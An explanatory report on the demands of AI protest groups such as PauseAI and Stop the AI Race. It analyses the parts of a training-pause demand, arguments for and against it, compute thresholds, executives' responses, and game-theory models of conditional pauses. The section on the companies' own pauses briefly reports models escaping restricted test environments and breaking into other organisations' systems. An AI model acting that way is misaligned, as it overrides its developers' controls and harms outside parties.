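# What AI protests can demand besides a pause on training large models

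## What have AI protests demanded, and what makes up a demand?

Since 2023, people worried about artificial intelligence have protested outside AI companies, parliaments and government departments in a growing number of countries. Among companies, they most often march on Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of these protests have called for some version of a pause, in which companies would stop training new AI models above a certain level but people could keep using existing ones. Some groups have other demands, such as a permanent ban, citizens' assemblies with legal power over AI, or a stop to new data centres.

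In this report, a demand is the specific act protesters want from a named company or public body. Organisers usually call it an "ask". The target is the person or body that could grant it.

The demand for a pause can be traced to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The letter, which gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. PauseAI, the group behind many of the early protests, later used GPT-4 as the reference point for its own demand.

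### Training runs, thresholds and pauses

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers start with numbers that produce nonsense, pass huge amounts of text and other data through the model on specialised chips, and adjust the numbers a little each time so that the output improves. This whole process is a training run. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability yet reached, so it stops being a frontier model once developers build something sufficiently better.

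A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. PauseAI set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can make the same estimate before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

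The weakness of the threshold is that it measures the calculations used to train a model, which are only an indirect measure of its abilities. If better methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability, a model that would have been at the threshold falls well below it, with the same ability as before. For this reason, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft agreement between states, includes an article under which governments would lower the limits over time. It also has two limits, a "Moratorium Threshold" and a "Danger Threshold" above which states would regulate developers.

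A training pause stops the training of models above a stated level of computing power or capability. Existing models stay in use, and smaller or specialised ones can usually still be trained. PauseAI exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. When its members rallied in San Francisco in 2024, KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* noted that the group was not asking for a halt to routine AI products.

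### The parts of a demand

A complete demand has six parts: a target, an act, a trigger, a deadline, a way of checking compliance, and an ending condition. The trigger is the event or condition that brings the act into force, such as a treaty's signature or a promise from a rival. Checking compliance, which policy writers call verification, lets outsiders find out whether the target keeps its word. The ending condition determines when the target may go back to what it was doing.

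Few protest demands have all six parts, and a gap is not always a mistake, because a placard doesn't need the detail of a law. But each gap gives the target some leeway. A company can agree to a demand with no check on compliance and carry on as before, or agree to one with no deadline and never begin. If the ending condition is missing, it is unclear whether the protesters want a pause or a ban.

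PauseAI's GPT-4 demand is a good example because the group wrote it out in full, in a proposal dated 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024). Its members had marched for the demand in May of that year.

The *target* of a demand is hard to identify. PauseAI wrote that individual countries "can and should" pause now, especially the United States or California. It then conceded that no country or company would give up its competitive position for long while others continued, and concluded that a pause needed a treaty signed by every member state of the United Nations. In a draft of its page for the May 2024 protests, PauseAI (2024) made separate demands of three groups. It asked policymakers to forbid companies to build a superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans at nearly all mental tasks), but asked companies only to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. It asked delegates to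 that month's AI summit in Seoul to put safety before economic growth. These demands differ greatly in scope, and only the one addressed to policymakers would stop a training run.

The *act* is much more exact. No one may train a general AI system "more powerful than GPT-4" unless its safety can be guaranteed, and a system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters (a trillion);
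- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers or regulators would expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

Inspectors could in principle count parameters and operations, but the capability test requires somebody to forecast what a model will be able to do before it exists. The test is meant to cover efficient models that fall below both numerical limits. For models below the prohibited size, PauseAI also wanted a new international agency to approve training runs above a second threshold, which it suggested setting at one billion parameters, a thousandth of the prohibited size.

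PauseAI set no *trigger* for a country acting alone, which should simply begin. The trigger for the global version is the treaty. PauseAI gave no *deadline* for either. The Future of Life Institute was firmer on timing in its letter, asking for an immediate start and a minimum length.

For *checking* compliance, PauseAI listed chip tracking, inspections of data centres and chip factories, monitoring of energy use, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers. It argued that worldwide oversight is feasible because so few firms make advanced AI chips. The agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. PauseAI did not specify a penalty for a government that cheats.

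The *ending condition* is the most demanding part. The pause lasts "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control", which sets one technical condition and one political one. PauseAI added that the technical problem may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems and the pause could be permanent. Many readers at the time saw a much less strict version. In *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, which covered the May protests for TIME, Gordon (2024) wrote that development could continue if companies first let outsiders evaluate their models thoroughly. PauseAI itself warns in its text that relying on evaluations alone is not enough.

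GPT-4 also soon became outdated as the threshold. KQED reported that OpenAI announced a more advanced version of its chatbot on the day of the May 2024 protests. By 4 February 2025, PauseAI's proposal had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and called for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). This wording will not go out of date, but it lacks the fixed threshold that made the older demand easy to test.

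### Who has marched for what

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, which describes a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as the group's first public action. An early list of past protests on PauseAI's site has slightly earlier entries, at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco. At the Brussels protest, on 23 May, PauseAI demanded that governments hold a summit on AI risk and pause development until they were "sufficiently prepared". PauseAI (2023) argued that companies will not stop voluntarily, so governments must make them, and that no government wants to stop first, so governments must meet. Volpicelli (2023), in *Rag-tag group*, reported a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable."

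That October the organisers announced protests at seven locations in six countries, in a post titled *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. On 1 November PauseAI protested outside Bletchley Park in England, where the British government was hosting the first AI Safety Summit. The group had asked for this kind of meeting in May, when a handful of people protested in Brussels, but that protest is unlikely to have brought the summit about.

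According to Gordon, the protests of 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, took place in thirteen countries. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported protests in fourteen cities and quoted PauseAI's aim of convincing "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" at the summit.

In 2025 the demands began to vary more. PauseAI protested around the French AI summit in February, and in June it gathered at Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking its safety commitments. Stop AI, a separate San Francisco group, demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building human-level AI and ban such work permanently, according to its self-description in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. In September protesters at Google DeepMind made a more limited demand. According to Stop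 The AI Race (2026), their main request was a conditional pause, a promise to pause if every other major developer credibly does the same.

At a rally at the European Parliament in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) invited people to sign a statement for a global pause. On 28 February, protesters marched past AI companies' offices in London. PauseAI (2026) wanted the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules. They could meet this demand by making a statement, without immediately stopping any training run. The march's co-organiser, Pull the Plug, is a new British group that calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

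The next marches were in San Francisco, under the name Stop the AI Race. Their leader, Michaël Trazzi, was a former AI researcher who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind the year before. On 21 March the marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI and asked the chief executives for the conditional pause (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). On 11 July a larger crowd took the same demand to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them then kept protesting at Anthropic's headquarters and planned to return daily until it was met, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026).

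By 17 September the list of demands had grown. The group marched past Dreamforce, a large technology conference, to City Hall. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* records demands for a pause, a global treaty, and for employees to leave their jobs. It also records a request that the mayor and the Board of Supervisors declare a local AI state of emergency, which they could have done that week.

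Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate, civil rights and union organisers, arranged rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses for the national walkout of 20 October 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Protesters demanded a freeze on AI development, a term that recalls the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, but the condition for ending it varied by city. In San Francisco, the freeze was meant to give the public and Congress time to set rules. Boston organisers wanted it to last until stronger safety measures and public oversight were in place, as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported. In Denver, a speaker also called for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.

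Turnout estimates often differ, most of all for the July march. Financial Express (2026) put it at about 400. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave a lower number, taken from the San Francisco Chronicle, and *San Francisco*, from the German outlet Rote Fahne News, gave a figure between the two. The local reporter Hunter (2026) wrote of "hundreds" in *Photos*, and the writer Robin Sloan, who marched, wrote of "the low hundreds". Torrez (2026) covered the September protest for local television in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

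| Protest | Attendance, and who gave the figure |
|---|---|
| Brussels, 23 May 2023 | 5 (Volpicelli) |
| London, 13 May 2024 | about 20 (Gordon) |
| San Francisco, 13 May 2024 | about a dozen (KQED) |
| London, 28 February 2026 | more than 300 (PauseAI, an organiser); about 300 at the peak (Transformer); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug, an organiser, in Transformer) |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | "dozens" (Campbell); nearly 200 (Trazzi, the organiser, in Financial Express) |
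| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | over 200 (Hindustan Times, from the San Francisco Chronicle); about 350 (Rote Fahne News); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | about two dozen (Torrez); "dozens" (Africanews) |
| San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | about two dozen (KQED) |

The London figures are compatible, since the crowd at its peak is smaller than the total who came during the day. The March figures are further apart, and the higher one comes from the man who organised the march. July's crowd was probably between 200 and 400. On any of these counts, both autumn protests in San Francisco were much smaller than July's, so the crowds there did not keep growing. The October protests can be called large because of the number of places where they were held.

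### Demands, slogans and reasons

Most signs at a march do not state a demand. Those that Financial Express noted in July included "Stop slop", "Survival over profits" and "AI is not inevitable". None of these gives anyone a specific action to take. "Pause AI" comes closer because it names an action, but it doesn't specify who should pause or when the pause would end. The organisers' actual demand, which was too long to fit well on a sign, was one sentence about what chief executives must publicly commit to.

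Reporters often blur the difference between a protest's demand and its goal. Financial Express quoted that sentence exactly, then described the crowd as wanting companies to restrict all new model training. Hindustan Times wrote that Trazzi's group wanted an international agreement, including China, to temporarily halt the development of stronger models. Such an agreement is the goal, and the marchers asked that afternoon for a chief executive's promise as a step toward it. A company could make that promise without bringing the agreement any closer.

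A demand is separate from the reasons for it, and people can make the same demand for different reasons. Hunter Glenn, who marched at Anthropic in July, lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer started using AI tools, but told the Los Angeles Times that he worried more about the threat to civilisation. Others on the march spoke of rents or the environment. A demand also may not address the reason behind it. The student who organised a walkout at the Colorado School of Mines in October complained to Denver7 that classmates use AI for tests and homework. A training pause would not remove the tools they already use.

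## What are the arguments for and against demanding a training pause?

In *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023), Joseph Miller, Holly Elmore and Joep Meindertsma, three organisers of PauseAI's early protests, separated the question of whether a training pause would make the world safer from the question of whether protesters should demand one. They wrote that calling for a pause could force companies to try harder on safety even if a pause is a bad policy, and that it might turn companies against anyone who worries about extinction even if a pause is a good one. Defenders of the pause tend to argue about the demand and critics about the policy, so they often don't address each other's arguments.

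### The case for one simple demand

Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who is now PauseAI's chief executive, defends the pause mainly as something people can organise around. In 2026, he and a colleague, Matilda da Rui, called the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, and said they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. Until then, they argued, a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a list of carefully hedged policies. Part of their evidence is a conversation in Brussels that February with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. A politician in her position has to see how many voters care, and letters are easier to count when they all ask for the same thing.

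Organisers can still fit the demand to a particular target. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* (September 2026), Fournes suggested that Americans ask Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and that Britons ask their government to convene a summit on such a treaty.

Fournes also thinks a precise demand makes it harder for politicians or companies to capture a movement, that is, to turn its support to their own ends. Suppose a company offers to set up a safety board in exchange for campaigners' endorsement. People who joined to support "AI safety" might accept, but people who joined to demand a pause can ask whether any training has stopped.

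Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation, argued in 2023 that "Pause AI" was a clearer demand than the alternatives. She thought "Align AI", meaning that developers should make AI systems reliably do what people intend, was too technical for a public message, and "Regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things, while "Pause AI" was hard to misread in a harmful way. She also argued that a pause would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their product was safe before continuing. At present, they may carry on until someone shows that it is too dangerous. She has since added that campaigners who open with what they consider realistic concede part of their demand before anyone has asked them to.

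Miller argued in 2024 that a pause would require little of ordinary people. Climate protesters want to rebuild the energy system, he said, while AI protesters want to stop a technology that doesn't exist yet. He conceded that people might be giving up large future benefits, but doubted that many would be upset about it. He also thought the demand was hard to distort because the policy is in the group's name. Coverage of the May 2024 protests counts against that, since TIME described a pause that companies could end by letting outsiders evaluate their models.

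Both also defend the slogan as honest. Elmore felt it would be wrong to keep her warnings from the public, and the 2023 post suggested that "Pause AI" might be the most accurate way to tell the world what its authors believed. But the slogan also let people protest together without agreeing on which models the pause should cover. Miller wrote in 2024 that he would accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new GPT model. He put GPT-5 at about that level, so he could accept a pause that began after its release. Elmore wanted to pause first and sort out the technical details later. PauseAI's written demand ruled out anything more powerful than GPT-4.

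In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht sees a danger in having one specific demand. He argues that people commit to vague ideas and specific demands, and judge their movement by its progress on the demands. If the leaders later want to change course, followers may feel betrayed, and the movement may split. Da Rui and Fournes may be ready to swap the pause for something better, but the people they recruited with it may not be. PauseAI dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand by early 2025, but this hardly tests Leicht's claim, because the group changed the threshold and kept the pause.

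### What the organisers were unsure of

Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma published their post to promote the October 2023 protests, yet most of it consists of open questions. They listed seven considerations about a pause:

- whether the risk from AI is acceptable if nobody pauses;
- how dangerous a "hardware overhang" would be, in which better chips accumulate during a pause and developers put them all to use when it ends;
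- how far safety research depends on having more capable models to study;
- whether anyone could stop research into better algorithms while letting safety research continue;
- whether a political body exists that could impose and enforce a pause, and what should end it;
- whether open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, makes an effective pause impossible;
- whether the extra time would be worth its cost, given the answers to the rest.

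The post gives a confident answer only to the first question, and that answer is no. Most of the later objections to the policy are pessimistic answers to the other questions.

They raised six more considerations about protesting. Protests might make AI a partisan issue, or use up goodwill that people working inside companies and governments need. Advocacy might not work, or might not be worth the time of people who could do safety research. In favor of protesting, pause campaigners might be well placed to expose "safety-washing", meaning rules that sound protective but don't reduce the risk of extinction. Finally, they asked whether campaigners should weigh consequences like these at all, or just say what they believe.

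The protest organisers asked whether a specific policy demand fails to convey a real understanding of the problem. A passer-by who reads "Pause AI" may never learn why the marchers want a pause. If the government then offers some other measure, that person can't judge whether it deals with the danger. Someone who understood the danger could, but understanding alone doesn't give officials a specific measure to adopt. The organisers left the question open, though they wrote that a different message might serve better if the protests were really about how severe the risk is.

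Fournes has since said that the real product of PauseAI's work is a large group of people who understand catastrophic risk, and that the demand for a pause brings them together. This could be right, but it needs evidence that people who come for the slogan go on to understand the risk. The results da Rui and Fournes cite, such as a presence in more than 15 countries and 300 people at the London march, mostly show how many people took part.

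### Would other rules do more?

Eevee🔹 (2024) asked *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI safety write. Marcus Abramovitch replied that nearly all regulation slows AI development, because developers have to spend time complying with it. Governments could require registers of models and chips, tests for dangerous capabilities, or better protection against the theft of a model's parameters. He argued that a pause would only cause delay, while each of these measures would also do something useful.

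Greg Colbourn answered that none of these rules matters unless developers have to stop when a model crosses a danger line. He thought companies had arguably crossed several such lines already without slowing down. He is right that a test does nothing by itself, and Abramovitch also doesn't address how much each rule would slow development. Registering a model might take only a week, so it can't replace a pause of several years.

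But a pause would need much of Abramovitch's list. PauseAI wants its pause to last until developers know how to build these systems safely, and somebody will have to run tests to see whether they do. Inspectors looking for a secret training run would want a register of chips. Da Rui and Fournes leave such details to policy organisations, which works only if those organisations ask for them at the same time.

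In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett objected to the delay itself. He argued that if AI could bring a cure for cancer in five years instead of fifteen, everyone who would have died of cancer in between has a reason to want it sooner. He would reject a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting one that lowered it by 10 percentage points.

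Those figures are far apart, but a rough calculation can suggest how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or 300 million in five years. Suppose that getting advanced AI five years sooner would save a tenth of them, or 30 million people. With 8 billion people alive, a five-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives on average. The reduction would have to be larger if AI were expected to save more people. Counting people not yet born would make a much smaller reduction enough, which is why Matrice Jacobine told Barnett that his argument depended heavily on population ethics, the study of how to value future lives.

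Colbourn replied that people would never accept even a 1% chance of such a disaster from any other industry. That is a strong reason to want the risk gone, but it supports a pause only if a pause would remove much of the risk. Barnett thinks a large reduction is implausible, while PauseAI's supporters think safety researchers and governments lack time more than anything else. Neither side has a measurement of how much a pause would reduce the risk.

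Abramovitch also called a pause of any meaningful length "incredibly unlikely". Da Rui and Fournes say this belief is self-fulfilling, because people who think the race cannot be stopped don't try to stop it. They add that an organised public would help any serious safety policy, so the work would be useful even if a pause never came. The second argument is stronger. By their account, a pause has five preconditions, and a movement can supply three of them: a public mandate, political will in several major powers, and the capacity to act quickly after a triggering event. Experts and policy organisations would have to provide the other two, an elite consensus and a ready-to-use technical framework.

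### What if governments grant the wrong pause?

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raised a different worry in 2023. If it were up to him, he wrote, the world would pause immediately. (He is married to Anthropic's president, and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.) His ideal pause would be global and would cover new algorithms and the most useful training chips as well as training runs. He feared that people who campaigned for a pause would get a partial one instead:

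- some countries pause, and researchers move to the others;
- governments ban large training runs but not better algorithms, more chips or improvements to finished models, so that progress is extraordinarily fast once the ban ends or someone finds a way round it;
- the rules have so many loopholes that they work on trust, and the most careful developers stop while the least careful carry on;
- governments pass no law, or one aimed at the wrong thing, and again the careful developers are the ones who drop out.

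The second outcome is the hardware overhang from the 2023 list. Suppose a government bans training runs above a fixed size for four years, and the computing power a company can use doubles each year. When the ban ends, the company can train a model with sixteen times as much computing power as before, in one step. Without the ban, the company would have trained models of the sizes in between, and its researchers might have noticed warning signs along the way.

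Elmore accepted that this was a serious potential harm. One remedy she mentioned, which she credited to Jaime Sevilla, was to raise the limit in small, scheduled steps. This would probably help, but it is closer to a speed limit than a pause, and a movement that asked for it would lose some of the simplicity she valued. Another was to control chip production more tightly. That could seriously damage firms such as Nvidia, which people who tell pollsters they support a pause may not have in mind.

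Karnofsky also gave examples of pauses he would and wouldn't welcome, with little confidence in either judgement. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those used for the best models at the time would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, if the public broadly supported it. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president had a good chance of cancelling it. Public support is a large part of the difference between these cases, and protesters are trying to build it. Fournes similarly argues that one leader can undo overnight what another did overnight, unless an organised public defends it.

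PauseAI's leaders have also narrowed their demand, which addresses Karnofsky's first fear. Da Rui and Fournes say they want a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause". In 2024 the group still wanted individual countries to pause on their own. The new demand would be safer if met, but it is harder to win.

Karnofsky preferred an agreement to pause if stated conditions are met, because people who doubt the risk today could still accept it. Others have suggested waiting until AI is on the edge of superintelligence, so that researchers can study the models most like it. Elmore objected that nobody knows where the edge is, that a pause right beside it would be precarious, and that campaigners can't predict how long it will take to win one.

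### Why a compute threshold ages

In March 2023, a training limit set at GPT-4 would have ruled out only models that did not yet exist. Developers have since trained many models with more computing power than GPT-4 needed, so campaigners who keep that limit have to explain what should happen to those models. Raising the limit to the largest current model solves this problem only until someone trains a larger one.

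A higher number doesn't fix the underlying problem, because developers can now make a model more capable in several ways without a much larger initial training run.

After the initial training on text, a developer can use reinforcement learning, which involves setting the model problems in mathematics or programming, letting it make many attempts, and adjusting its parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. An inspector can count the computing this uses, but the rule has to specify whether to add it to the computing used for the initial training. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the initial training and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above PauseAI's old threshold of 10^25, but if the company can treat the two stages as separate training runs, both are below it.

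Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halves each year, then after four years a developer can match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP with about 6 × 10^23. To keep the same limit on ability, a government would have to halve its computing threshold every year, and it would need to know how fast algorithms were improving.

A company can often get better answers from a model, without changing the model's parameters, by spending more on computing for each answer. The model can work through a problem at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. A limit on training doesn't restrict this, so a company that stopped training today could still get better answers from the models it has.

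Supporters of a pause can answer by proposing limits that fall over time, as in the 2023 draft treaty, or PauseAI's test of expected capability. Elmore answers more generally that protesters should say what a law must achieve, and legislators can work out the wording.

A demand to pause training of "the most powerful general AI systems" works well on a placard, but it is hard to put into practice without a numerical threshold. A company can claim that its next model isn't one of those systems, and protesters will have a hard time proving otherwise.

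### The companies' own pauses

In August and September 2026, two of the companies that protesters march on paused some of their training after their models had escaped from restricted test environments or broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported for TIME, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI wrote in a later post, *Path to Astra*, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had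 paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

OpenAI's September pause was broader and shorter. It covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use of those models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Both of OpenAI's pauses are now over.

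OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart training. It fixed the flaws it had found and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They said they had not verified its repairs to those weaknesses.

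These pauses make it harder to argue that a leading company cannot stop training while its rivals are free to continue. They don't refute Abramovitch, who was talking about a pause of meaningful length, because 11 days of security repairs is far less than waiting until AI is safe and under democratic control. OpenAI can also now answer "Pause AI" by saying that it has already paused twice, so protesters who want more must specify how long the pause should last and who decides when it ends.

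## What changes if the demand is to pause only when rivals do?

At Stop the AI Race's San Francisco marches in March and July 2026, protesters asked each company's chief executive to promise publicly to pause frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", as Financial Express quoted from the group's website. A company could make this promise and keep training until its rivals stopped. This answers the usual objection to pausing, that a company that stops alone only gives up its place to a competitor.

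The demand has a clear target and a clear first step, a statement that a chief executive could make in an afternoon. The pause itself is less clear. Existing systems would stay in use, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work, according to Hindustan Times. Before the July march, the group's leader, Trazzi, wrote in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that the condition covered every other major AI company "(and China)". The demand has no deadline or condition for ending the pause, and the word "credibly" leaves open how anyone would check.

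Marchers in London in February 2026 made an easier demand, that chief executives publicly back a pause. One marcher, whose account appeared on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026), said the aim was to get Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to support a "pause in principle". A chief executive can do that without saying what his own company would do, whereas the San Francisco demand would commit the company to pausing if its rivals did.

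### How the company heads have answered

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came closest, before either march. When a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause in January 2026, he answered "I think so." Campaigners have since described this answer differently. Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had agreed to pause if everyone else did. Stop The AI Race (2026) told its marchers that he was open to a conditional pause, and PauseAI said that he would support one in principle. The weaker readings are safer, because a brief interview answer is not company policy, and his didn't specify which rivals count or what would convince him that they had stopped.

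Amodei's answers have varied more. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. The Anthropic Institute, part of his company, later went further. In a passage quoted in Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), it said it expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. Sloan thought this was the marchers' demand with a few extra clauses. Trazzi replied that expecting to do something isn't committing to it. He has a point, because Anthropic could decide not to pause without breaking a promise.

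In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress and argued that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But it added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei also set out four levels of possible agreement with China, the highest being a full pause. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, it would stop. The blogger thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complained that this still doesn't settle whether Amodei would want a pause that every relevant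 party joined. The first reason would no longer apply if China paused too, but the other two would.

Altman replied to the September essay by saying the industry needed to "pace the frontier", according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He endorsed a slower pace but did not promise a pause. OpenAI's charter contains an older conditional promise, which Stop The AI Race describes as a commitment to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Applying that promise would require someone to judge which lab was closer.

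Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The marchers want the reverse, because their demand covers what companies develop and leaves existing products alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had rejected the whole approach in July, saying that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. None of these statements is the promise the marchers asked for.

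### An example with two developers

Whether such a promise would hold depends on what a company could gain by breaking it. Suppose there are only two developers, and each must either pause or race. The table shows what one of them earns, using invented numbers to illustrate the incentives.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 (or 2) | 1 |

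Suppose that if its rival pauses, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position. Promises alone don't help, because each developer still gains 1 by breaking its promise once the other has paused. Someone has to impose a penalty of more than 1 for cheating, or more than 2 if inspectors catch it only half the time.

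Now suppose racing alone earns only 2, perhaps because the winner would own a system it couldn't control. A developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. Each developer will then pause without enforcement if it trusts the other enough, and a public promise from the other is a reason for more trust.

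People who disagree about the conditional pause often disagree about how much a developer would gain by racing alone. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which implies the largest possible gain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A developer who takes that seriously should expect to gain less from winning. So protesters can also help a conditional pause by convincing companies that a lone winner would be in danger too.

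Repeating the choice makes cheating less attractive. Suppose the developers choose again every month, and a developer that catches its rival cheating goes back to racing. The developer that cheated gets 4 in the first month and 1 in the second, for a total of 5, but would have got 6 over the two months by keeping its promise. Repetition discourages cheating only if a month's lead doesn't decide the race, though. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

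The example also treats the developers as equals, which they rarely are. The New Indian Express' columnist describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. The model has four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the prize, how sure they are that the prize exists, and the harm from losing control. The columnist reports that the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips is cut. This would count against relying on export controls to make a pause safe, though a two-player model is weak evidence about real governments.

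### Why "every lab" is hard to satisfy

A promise that depends on all developers becomes much less likely to take effect as their number grows. Suppose there are six major labs and each has an 80% chance of making the promise, independently of the others. The chance that all six make it is 0.8^6, or about 26%. To reach even odds, each lab's chance would have to be about 89%. If one lab is reluctant, with only a 10% chance of making the promise, and the other five stay at 80%, the chance that all six make it falls to about 3%.

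Real companies don't decide independently. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, so a firm promise from one company might quickly bring others. That would make the true chance higher than 26%, although one refusal can also lead to others.

Campaigners could settle for five of the six labs, which would happen about 66% of the time on the same assumptions. But the lab left out could then overtake the rest, and the others know this when they decide whether to sign.

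The wording also leaves it unclear who goes first. If six labs each promise to pause once the other five do, they all keep their promises whether they pause together or all keep training. A start date would fix this. For example, each lab could promise to pause on 1 March if all the others have signed by then. An agreed trigger would also work. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have all frontier developers pause certain research when safety tests detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

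### What inspectors could and could not check

A lab that wants to know whether its rivals have stopped can start by finding out how many chips they have. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 FLOP, PauseAI's old threshold, in about three days. If it secretly used one chip in twenty for training, it would need about 58 days. A training run a hundred times larger would take almost sixteen years at that rate. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can therefore rule out a very large secret training run more easily than a small one.

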